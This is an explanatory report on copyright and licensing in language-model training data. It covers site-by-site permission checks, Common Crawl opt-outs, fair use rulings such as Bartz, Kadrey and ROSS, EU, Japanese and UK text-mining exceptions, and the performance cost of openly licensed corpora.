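### The order of checks

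A builder can start with the sites that supply the most text and decide site by site. For each one, the useful order is:

1. Find the web address and crawl date of every record. If the corpus has neither, record the source as unresolved.
2. Work out who wrote the text: the site's owner, its users or somebody else.
3. Look for a licence from that person on the archived page, and read the words around the notice to see what it covers.
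4. Search for other copies of a few passages, to find out whether the site took them from elsewhere.
5. Read the site's terms, robots.txt and other signals, both as they were at the time of the crawl and as they are now.
6. Compare the result with each planned act, and remove the site or rely on a copyright exception where permission is missing.

Opt-out signals come after the licence because they matter most for pages without one. If a writer has released a page under CC BY, the hosting company's robots.txt rule does not cancel that permission, although it may still be a reason not to crawl the page.

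A builder who wants to rely only on permission should leave out sites too small to check, as both Kandpal and van Oort did for pages they found in Common Crawl.

### When the terms changed after the crawl

If a site removes an open licence after the crawl, the earlier permission normally still applies to the version that was crawled. The archived page, with its licence notice and date, is the evidence for that permission. It does not cover text that the owner added later.

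When a website opts out after its text has been collected, there was usually no earlier licence, only an absence of objection. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from widely visited sites, more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from websites that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl from those same pages. The old copies are still in the corpus, and anyone who downloads them today makes a new copy after the owner has objected.

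*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model from Switzerland, applies current robots.txt rules to old web text. The developers ranked websites by how much text they contributed and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. They downloaded each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025, and if it blocked AI crawlers from any content, they deleted that content from all their data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

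Some dataset builders treated a site's text as usable if they could not retrieve a robots.txt file. This rule is weak for sites that have closed, since an owner may have objected before shutting down. Common Crawl's archive holds dated robots.txt files for many sites, so a builder can also check the last known version and follow whichever is stricter, that version or the current file. The current file may also belong to a new owner of the domain.

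Common Crawl does not offer a copy of its archive with opted-out pages removed. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a registry of the legal opt-out requests it had received, partly to warn people who use its data. One entry covers more than 900 news websites. The organisation says that it cannot edit archive files after publication. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, the organisation drops the affected addresses from later crawls and hides them in its public search tools, but no content file has changed since 2016. A page missing from the search tools may therefore still be in the archive.

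In June 2026, Tobitt reported that Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, had told Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had. Digital Content Next's lawyers argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* describes a separate demand for the registry to carry a clear warning to users. Common Crawl's director denies misleading publishers and says the organisation has been open about how slow removal is. Common Crawl has not removed the sites listed in the registry from its old crawls, so builders who use those crawls have to check them against the registry and delete the listed sites themselves.

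## Training without permission: fair use and text-mining exceptions

Most of the web text left after a builder removes the opted-out sites has no licence, and neither does most fan fiction or film dialogue. Training on this material without permission requires a copyright exception. In the United States that is usually fair use, and in the EU it is one of the two text and data mining exceptions, whose conditions a developer can check in advance.

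### The four factors

Suppose a company copies a fan story from AO3 and uses it to train a program that writes fiction for paying customers. If the writer sued, the company would have to prove fair use, and the court would weigh the four factors in section 107 of the US copyright statute.

The first fair use factor is the purpose and character of the use. It helps the company if its purpose differs from the writer's, and hurts it if it is making money by doing much the same thing. AI companies rely on a 2015 decision in which a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of library books because it used the copies for a search tool that showed readers only snippets. They argue that training also copies text in order to learn about it. The writer would reply that the finished program produces stories for people to read, which is what the fan story is for.

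The nature of the work favours the writer, since copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing, but this factor rarely decides a case.

The company copied the whole story, which normally counts against fair use. Courts accept complete copies when a legitimate purpose needs them, as they did for Google's search tool. They also consider how much of the text reaches the public, so the company's case is stronger if filters stop the program from quoting long passages.

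The last factor is the effect on the market for the story. The program might reproduce the story, so that people read the copy instead. The writer might lose a fee for a training licence. The program might also cause what lawyers call market dilution, by producing so many similar stories that readers never find the original, even if none of the new ones copies it.

Counting lost licence fees as harm is circular, because every unlicensed use costs the owner whatever they could have charged. If those fees always counted, almost nothing would be fair use, so courts count only fees from licensing markets that exist or are likely to develop. Dilution may cause real harm, but copyright has traditionally protected authors from copying, not from competition.

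A fan writer who gives stories away has few sales to lose. But fair use's market-effect factor also covers potential markets, and fan stories sometimes become commercial books. *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, began as free *Twilight* fan fiction.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than counting them. They may also judge each act of copying separately. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not, and Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

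### Bartz v. Anthropic: lawful training, unlawful library

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from Books3 and two larger libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic kept the files in a central library and trained its Claude models on selected parts of it.

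On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled on each kind of copy. He found that the training was highly transformative and therefore fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had filters to prevent this. He rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing books. He also held that the authors had no right to a market in training licences.

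Scanning the print books was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each one and replaced the paper copy with a digital one. The pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic had kept those books permanently, including books it might never train on. Alsup held that buying a copy later did not excuse pirating the book in the first place.

Alsup then let authors and publishers sue as a group over the books from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. He left out Books3 because its records made it too hard to identify the books. The group included only owners of books registered with the Copyright Office early enough to qualify for statutory damages, which run from $750 to $150,000 per work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court approved the settlement in July 2026.

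The settlement resolved the remaining claim, which was about acquiring and keeping the books, though it is often described as payment for training. It does not license future training or cover claims about what Claude writes. It also ended the authors' case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. His ruling came from a trial court, so no other judge has to follow it. A group limited to people with registered copyrights would exclude nearly every fan writer, because few register their stories.

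### Kadrey v. Meta: a win on a thin record

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had considered licensing books for its Llama models, then downloaded them from pirate libraries instead.

Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he disagreed with Alsup about the market. He rejected the comparison with a class of schoolchildren because a model lets one person generate countless competing books. He thought this flood of new works could reduce sales of the originals, and he expected such market dilution to defeat fair use in many cases. He thought ordinary romance or spy novels were at greater risk than the work of famous authors.

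Meta won because the authors had hardly argued market dilution and had no useful evidence of it. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their books and that they had lost the chance to license them for training. Their own expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books, and Chhabria rejected the licensing argument as circular. His ruling applied only to these thirteen authors, and he stressed that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

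The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup considered the pirated library separately from training, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose. He thought the source might still matter, for instance if the downloads had helped the pirate sites, but the authors had not shown this. A separate claim, that Meta had shared pieces of the books with other users while downloading them, remained in the case.

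### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS: copying to replace the source

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion.

ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS used the memos to train its search engine to find passages that answer a question. The search engine generated no text and showed users only text from public court opinions.

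In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (29 September 2026), the Third Circuit held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. It called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews the court's treatment of the four fair use factors in the ROSS case. ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The court considered this use "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Google's book search could lead a reader to buy the book, whereas ROSS wanted customers to stop using Westlaw.

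ROSS also cited older cases in which programmers had copied software to reach parts that copyright does not protect. The court distinguished those cases because the programmers had needed to copy. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote. ROSS had used the headnotes because they were easier, though it could have written its own questions from some ten million court opinions.

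The court found that the nature of the work slightly favoured ROSS, because headnotes are published and largely factual. It found that the amount taken favoured Thomson Reuters. ROSS had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but it did not need to take any, and each headnote is a complete work.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had gone further on market harm. In 2023 he left the question to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data. In 2025 he changed his mind and held that harm to a potential market for training data was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. If other courts adopted that reasoning, almost any copyright owner could claim a lost market, because almost any text can be training data.

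Brinsa attributes the appeal ruling to substitution, because ROSS was building a replacement in Westlaw's own market, whereas Mills writes that the court gave weight to the licensing market. The facts support the substitution finding without relying on any theory about training licences, so a developer can be confident that building a direct replacement weighs heavily against fair use, but less confident about how much a lost licence fee adds.

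| Use | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz*: training | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Fair |
| *Bartz*: scanning bought books | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Fair |
| *Bartz*: pirated library | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors | Not fair |
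| *Kadrey*: training | Favours Meta | Favours authors | Favours Meta | Favours Meta, for lack of evidence | Fair |
| *Ross*: training | Favours Thomson Reuters | Slightly favours ROSS | Favours Thomson Reuters | Favours Thomson Reuters | Not fair |

### What critics and supporters make of Ross

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling's fair use analysis and argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways to express the idea. A headnote stating what a court decided leaves little room for different wording. If headnotes had no copyright, ROSS would not have needed a fair use defence.

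US courts had often accepted copying that happened out of public view as fair use, as in cases about plagiarism checkers and book scanning. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Matthew Sag found little in Bibas's opinion to explain why ROSS was different, beyond the similarity between what the two search tools did for lawyers. The appeal judges gave two better reasons, that ROSS intended to replace Westlaw and that it did not need the headnotes. The second is hard to apply to a language model, which needs a great deal of text but no particular book.

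*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), from the copyright owners' trade group, argues for the view in its title. The owners can argue that a chatbot that answers questions about the news serves the same purpose as a newspaper, however much computation happens in between. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but that lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested almost immediately.

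Unlike ROSS's tool, a story generator writes new text of the same kind as its training data. Writing new text makes its purpose easier to call transformative, but writing the same kind of text makes it easier to call a competitor. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the leading case against OpenAI is in New York.

ROSS also matters to people who buy training data, because on appeal the company did not dispute that it was responsible for copying by its contractor. The copied material was annotation, the kind of data that Mahari and colleagues think fair use is less likely to cover.

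### In re OpenAI, and a divided government

In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those from the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and had not yet ruled. Libraries, digital rights groups and technology companies mostly supported OpenAI, while publishers, record companies and the actors' and writers' unions supported the plaintiffs.

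According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the news publishers argued in October that copying articles, both to train models and to ground a chatbot's answers, serves the articles' original purpose of bringing news to readers. They added that the companies' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to learn general skills.

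That second argument resembles the point about necessity in *Ross*, but it could be too broad, because every group of owners could make it. A model could do without any one source, such as news, novels or forum posts, but it could not do without all of them. The publishers have a stronger answer if they can show that OpenAI valued news for its content, and so had a reason to license it.

They also reject the idea that putting an article online gives implied permission to train on it, pointing to their terms of use, their blocking of bots and the lawsuits. OpenAI and Microsoft reply that their models learn from the articles without reproducing them.

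Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that publishers assert 10.8 million works, which would come to $8.1 billion at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 each. The publishers want damages for each article, but US law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work for this purpose. A court that treated each day's newspaper as a single work would therefore award much less.

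In its May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office declined to call training fair or unfair in general. It described a range from non-commercial research that does not let a model reproduce works in its outputs, which is likely to be fair, to copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content when licences are reasonably available, which is unlikely to be. The Office accepted market dilution as a relevant harm but acknowledged that no court had yet applied it to AI. It also rejected the comparison with human learning because people do not make perfect copies of everything they read.

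In September 2026 the Justice Department urged Stein to find training fair, in a 20-page statement summarised in Albanese (2026), *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. The department called Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed" because it thinks a judgment about training should not consider harm from future outputs. It argued that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, so requiring them would leave a few firms in control of language models. It also warned of competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US copyright. In a footnote, it wrote that the Register of Copyrights' understanding deserved no deference.

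The statement does not bind Stein. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that it surprised the Copyright Office and the patent office. They also note that the department did not claim the same protection for outputs, so a judge could accept its argument and still find that a chatbot infringed copyright by repeating an article.

The competition argument is serious because few universities or small companies could afford a large book collection at HarperCollins's price. In Techdirt's *Fair use stories*, the editor Mike Masnick agrees with the department on this point and adds that losing fair use would threaten search engines and text-mining research. He finds the argument about foreign rivals weak and unnecessary. The department took no position on whether a licensing system could work, but if collective licences made small payments practical, as they do for music on the radio, small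 developers would not face the same barrier. Chhabria thought it ridiculous to suggest that rulings against AI companies would halt the technology, since companies that expect large profits can find a way to pay authors.

Stein's ruling will probably go to the federal appeals court for New York, which decided the Google scanning case and does not have to follow *Ross*.

### The two EU exceptions

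EU countries must allow text and data mining under two articles of a 2019 copyright directive. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, including commercial |
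| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, by an appropriate reservation |
| Can a contract forbid it? | No | Yes |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed with appropriate security, including to verify results | Allowed for as long as the mining needs them |
| Publishing the text | Not covered | Not covered |

A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. A university laboratory normally qualifies, but an individual hobbyist does not, even one who earns nothing. A company's own research department must rely on Article 4 instead.

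The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is good evidence that the text-mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive applies to training generative models. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if the article had nothing to do with training. Some owners still argue that lawmakers did not have generative AI in mind in 2019 and that a model which writes articles does more than find patterns. The exception also need not cover everything in the resulting model, and the Munich court in the lyrics case refused to extend it to songs that OpenAI's models had memorised.

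### Kneschke v. LAION

The best-known European ruling on building a training dataset concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke, a German photographer. He sold his pictures through an agency whose website terms prohibited automated programs. LAION, a German non-profit, downloaded a watermarked version of the photograph while building LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image links paired with descriptions. Its software compared each image with its description and kept the link and text if they matched. The published dataset does not contain the pictures.

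In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION under Germany's version of Article 3. It treated building a dataset as scientific research, even though the researchers might learn something only later, when they trained models on it. The court found that LAION's purpose was not commercial because it had published the dataset free of charge, although companies could also use it. Kneschke had not shown that any company both controlled LAION and got better access.

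The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025, accepting LAION's defence under both exceptions. The agency's terms were in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not shown that a program could have read them as an opt-out when LAION copied the picture in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

This reasoning may not extend to new copying. Software could not interpret a website's terms in 2021 but can easily do so now, so an owner who wrote the same sentence today would have a better argument that it counts as machine-readable.

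The ruling covers only downloading a picture to compare it with its description, and does not establish that anyone may train on the pictures or publish them. It therefore helps someone who builds a list of links, like trentmkelly's list of AO3 story numbers, far more than someone who posts the full text, as nyuuzyou did. That list would still need its own analysis, because an individual who publishes a dataset is not necessarily a research organisation.

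### Like Company v. Google

In April 2025, a Hungarian court referred *Like Company v. Google* to the EU's Court of Justice, asking, among other things, whether Article 4 covers training a chatbot. Like Company publishes news websites, one of which carried an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium near Lake Balaton. When asked, Google's chatbot gave a detailed summary of the article.

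The Hungarian court asks whether the chatbot communicates a publisher's text to the public when its answer partly matches that text, and whether it matters that the model produces its answer by predicting words. It also asks whether training a model involves reproducing the works and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. Finally, it asks whether the provider is responsible when a user's request leads the chatbot to reproduce part of an article.

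National courts throughout the EU must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation, so its answer on Article 4 carries far more weight than the Hamburg rulings. The Court could rule that Article 4 allows training and still hold Google responsible for an answer that repeats too much of an article. The US Justice Department similarly separates training from outputs.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

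Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its copyright law has let anyone use a work for data analysis, commercially or not, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses. Owners cannot simply opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Government guidance from 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. The guidance also excludes training meant to reproduce the creative expression in the training works, so a company that tunes a model on one fan writer's stories to generate close copies of them could fall outside the exception.

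The United Kingdom permits computational analysis only for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access to the work, and a contract cannot remove that right. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, but backed away after strong opposition from musicians, writers and publishers. Companies can also train elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI in a London case because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

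### Research, commercial models and unlawful copies

Non-profit researchers have the best legal position. A European university that collects public fan stories to study how models memorise text can rely on Article 3 regardless of the site's terms or robots.txt, provided it obtains the stories lawfully and keeps them secure. The Copyright Office's view favours an American university, but no rule makes research always fair use. The university should collect only what the study needs, prevent the model from reproducing stories and keep the files private. Giving the model to a company later is a new use, and under Article 3 a company that controls the project and gets first access can disqualify the project from the start.

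A company training a commercial model in the United States can cite *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, both of which found the training highly transformative. Neither ruling binds another court, and *Kadrey* depended on a lack of evidence that a better-prepared plaintiff might supply. The risk rises as the product gets closer to its sources. A general assistant whose training data includes some fan fiction has a fairly good argument. A paid fan fiction generator trained mainly on AO3 has a weaker one, because it resembles the stories in purpose and readership, and market dilution would be easiest to show for that kind of product. It would also help the company to record why it needed the material, because Ross lost partly for having an easy alternative. In the EU, the company must follow opt-outs under Article 4, and fair use is no defence for ignoring one.

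Unlawful copies are the riskiest material in every jurisdiction discussed here. Judge Alsup held that training was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Judge Chhabria left open whether the source of the copies could matter, and the Copyright Office thought that knowing use of pirated works should count against fair use but not settle the question. The EU exceptions require lawful access, so a developer who takes books from a pirate library cannot safely rely on either.

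Copies of the AO3 dataset fall between a pirate library and an ordinary web crawl. Unlike Anthropic, which downloaded pirated books instead of buying them, a developer who downloaded the dataset did not avoid paying, because anyone could read the stories free on AO3. But nyuuzyou had no permission to distribute the text, and a developer who uses one of the surviving copies after the takedown knows that the writers objected.

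## Training only on permitted data: what it costs

A developer who does not want to rely on fair use or a text-mining exception can leave out a source that lacks clear permission, replace it with other text, or buy a licence.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes an open model fine-tuned to draw conclusions from research articles. Only 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles had a permissive licence, so the author trained the public model on those and kept a second model, trained on all 2,657, private. The excluded articles still had a slight influence, because the program that picks passages for the model to read uses word counts from the whole collection. Word counts are unlikely to infringe copyright, but a developer who promises that excluded text played no part would have to check details like this.

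Leaving sources out costs more in pretraining, the first stage of training, which can take trillions of tokens.

### Four corpora and their rules

Researchers at the University of Toronto, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and other organisations built the Common Pile. The French company PleIAs built Common Corpus, and the non-profit ALEA Institute built KL3M. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, led work on the GPT-NL Public Corpus for a government-funded Dutch model.

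| Corpus | Size | Main sources | Share-alike text | Also left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes; 1.8 after filtering | Code, patents, research papers, forums, wikis, old books | Included | Non-commercial and no-derivatives text; text written by language models |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens in many languages | Government records, old books and newspapers, research papers, code, Wikipedia, video transcripts | Included | Text without an open licence or public-domain status |
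| KL3M | 132 million documents | US court and government documents, patents, company filings, EU and UK law | Excluded | Non-commercial and no-derivatives text; most attribution-only text |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 36 billion Dutch, 207 billion English, 48 billion German and Danish and 232 billion code tokens | Dutch council records, archives and court rulings; old English books; code | Excluded | Non-commercial and no-derivatives text; nearly all of Common Crawl |

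The rule on share-alike text makes the biggest difference to how much data a builder can use. Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites, which use share-alike licences, supplied 22% of the text that Kandpal and colleagues used to train their models on the Common Pile. A builder who excludes share-alike text loses both, along with most fan wikis.

In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) exclude Wikipedia from their training data. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation how a model developer could comply with Wikipedia's licence, and the foundation replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough. They also think share-alike terms would force developers to release their models under the same terms, which is a cautious reading, since an ordinary model is probably not an adaptation of its training text. They exclude text whose licence requires only attribution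 unless a developer can reasonably give the credit, for instance by naming the EU once for all its documents.

Van Oort and colleagues left out nearly all of Common Crawl because EU opt-outs can take any machine-readable form, and they knew of no tool that finds all of them with an acceptable error rate.

### Errors in corpora that call themselves open

In April 2025 Bommarito and colleagues wrote that even a cursory look at Common Corpus revealed a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text. They gave no count with the claim, and complained that PleIAs had not described how it checked copyright. The paper *Common Corpus*, published two months later, partly answers this complaint by describing a check on authors' lifetimes and publication dates for old works that no established library or archive vouches for. It also says that nearly all of the corpus comes with a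 source address and licence.

The paper does not answer a more specific objection from Kandpal and colleagues. They refused to use two of the sources in Common Corpus because they could not be confident that the copyright holders had supplied the licences. One is OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers with known errors in its licence records. The other is YouTube Commons, which contains transcripts of about two million videos whose uploaders had chosen an open licence.

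Both sources also reached the GPT-NL Public Corpus through Common Corpus. OpenAlex papers supply 48 billion of its 207 billion English tokens, and machine translations of YouTube transcripts supply 6.2 billion of its 36 billion Dutch tokens. Van Oort and colleagues wanted no wrongly labelled web pages, so it is odd that they accepted these much larger sources on weaker evidence.

The Common Pile probably contains errors too. Kandpal and colleagues warn that it may include some falsely licensed text, and that a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book. These corpora greatly reduce the risk of using unlicensed text, but none of them eliminates it.

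### Models of equal size

Kandpal and colleagues compared seven datasets by training identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each. The models had 1.7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the models trained on six of these datasets. "Comma" is the filtered version of the Common Pile, with the better sources repeated more often.

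| Training data | Permitted text only? | Average of seven tests | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | No | 43.7 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 29.1 |
| OSCAR | No | 40.9 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 27.6 |
| Comma | Yes | 40.8 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.5 |
| The Pile | No | 39.6 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 27.8 |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 37.6 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 27.0 |
| KL3M | Yes | 36.2 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.3 |

The model trained on Comma was well behind the FineWeb model on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. The two models tied on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but guessing would score 25%, so the tie means little. The tests were also in English, which puts the model trained on the multilingual Common Corpus at a disadvantage.

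Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of permitted text. It averaged 54.7% over eleven tests, while five models of the same size and training length, trained on unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6% and 54.5%. That lead depends on two programming tests. On the other nine, Comma averaged 58.9%, about a point below four of the five other models. On HellaSwag it scored 62.6%, against 70.3% to 77.6% for the others.

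These rivals, such as Meta's first LLaMA, date from 2023 and are now very old. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of similar size, averaged 71.3% on the same tests after training on 36 trillion tokens. Because that is 36 times as much training, the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of permitted text, but it does show how a shortage of text can hurt performance. The filtered Common Pile holds only about 460 billion tokens, so Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat many sources six times to reach a trillion. A second version, trained on two trillion tokens, repeated some sources up to 16 times and averaged 57.4%, between Llama 2 (55.8%) and DeepSeek's first language model (58.8%).

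TinyComma, a newer model trained only on the Common Pile, has 1.8 billion parameters. According to *Anchored Decoding* (2026), it did better than other open models of about its size but trailed the Comma models and models trained on unrestricted text.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) report a smaller gap in *MixtureVitae*. Their 211-billion-token dataset combines openly licensed text with a large amount of machine-written reasoning and instruction examples. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The model trained on MixtureVitae easily beat those trained on Comma and Common Corpus, and by the end had roughly caught up with the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on two other unrestricted datasets stayed ahead. The gains came mainly on exam questions, mathematics and code. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the MixtureVitae model only matched the Comma model.

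Nguyen and colleagues overstate the case when they call their dataset a fully permissive foundation. They include government websites that have no explicit licence, which they justify partly as fair use. They also accept web pages that contain a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA" and no phrase such as "all rights reserved". But when Kandpal and colleagues checked sites by hand, nearly half had an open licence on only part of their text.

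### The cost of honouring opt-outs

A less strict developer could use unlicensed web pages but drop the sites that object. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They took FineWeb-Edu and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full data and the other from the reduced data.

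The models trained on the reduced and full data performed about the same on ten general tests, averaging 42.8% and 42.5%. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6%. The model trained on the reduced data did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues also took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. It scored 46.9% on a test of health and science facts when the new data included the blocked medical sites, and 44.5% when it didn't.

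Republishing on other sites helps explain why general performance fell so little. In the full data, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267% still did after the newspaper's own site was removed. Much of the information therefore remained, along with text whose publisher had objected. The model trained on the reduced data still memorised slightly less of the newspaper. Its longest matching passages were about 8% shorter, and it answered slightly fewer questions about the articles correctly.

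This experiment measures how much performance models lose when developers respect objections, which is much less than they would lose if developers required permission. The other 92% of FineWeb-Edu stayed in the training data, and most of it has no licence. More sites have also opted out since January 2025, and Fan and colleagues do not know whether larger models would show the same result. The Swiss developers of *Apertus* applied opt-outs to a much larger training run. The report on the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), identifies every training dataset but does not claim that the project's practices are legally sufficient.

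### Fiction, dialogue and popular culture

None of these experiments asked a model to write a story or a conversation. The best evidence that permitted data is weak in these areas comes from the contents of the corpora. Three collections of public-domain books make up 1.9% of Comma's training mix. Most of these books were published before 1929, the US public-domain cut-off when Kandpal and colleagues collected them (it is now 1931). Video transcripts make up 0.5% of the mix, and wikis outside the Wikimedia group, which would include fan wikis, make up 1.4%. Removing wikis full of song lyrics and transcripts also removed dialogue. Much of the conversation in the mix comes from Stack Exchange, programmers' discussions on GitHub and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

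Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found HellaSwag scores depend heavily on blogs, tutorials and text about hobbies and sport, which are scarce in the Common Pile. This is only indirect evidence about popular culture, but it fits the pattern of results. Other choices widen the gap. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues deleted English Wikipedia articles about films, sporting events and living people to limit what their models memorised about individuals.

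Tests that use stories are less informative. In one, the model reads a short story and picks the right ending from two options. *Common Corpus* reports scores of 52.6% for PleIAs's model with 1.2 billion parameters, 59.4% for Google's Gemma 3 1B, and 51.7% for OLMo 1B, which was trained on public data that includes unlicensed text. Guessing would score 50%, so two of the three models could barely do the task.

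One fair criticism of public-domain text is that it is old and narrow. According to van Oort and colleagues, most of the Dutch text in Common Corpus is about 140 years old. Old text also contains the prejudices of its time, and PleIAs built a filter to find harmful language in its historical books and newspapers.

*Common Corpus* argues that old literature can teach a model more varied and creative styles without breaching copyright, and cites a study of ChatGPT conversations in which over 30% of requests involved creative writing. These books could teach a model how a novel sustains a plot, but not how today's teenagers talk or what happened in a recent television series. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, point out that about half of it dates from 2020 or later. However, code makes up 63% of the unfiltered collection, so much of the recent material is probably code rather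 than fiction.

Van Oort and colleagues designed GPT-NL to interpret documents that a user or database supplies, so it does not need to know everything itself. This design suits an assistant in a government office but would not help a program that writes fan fiction.

### Synthetic text

A developer can also fill gaps with synthetic (software-generated) text. Projects that use only permitted data disagree about when this is safe. Kandpal and colleagues exclude all text generated by language models, because it is unsettled whether people can freely choose a licence for the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Van Oort and colleagues allow a model to translate or reword a lawful source, but not to write about a topic from its own knowledge. For example, they replaced Wikipedia with Wikidata, a public database of facts. A program turned each fact into a Dutch sentence, and Microsoft's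 Phi-4 model made the sentences less repetitive, though they still fell short of human writing.

Phi-4's MIT licence lets people use the model, but it does not settle whether Microsoft had permission to use the text it was trained on. If a model used to rewrite training text has memorised a copyrighted passage, that passage could end up in the new corpus. Even Common Corpus contains some rewritten text, because PleIAs corrected scanning errors with a tool based on Meta's Llama 3 that can rewrite badly damaged passages.

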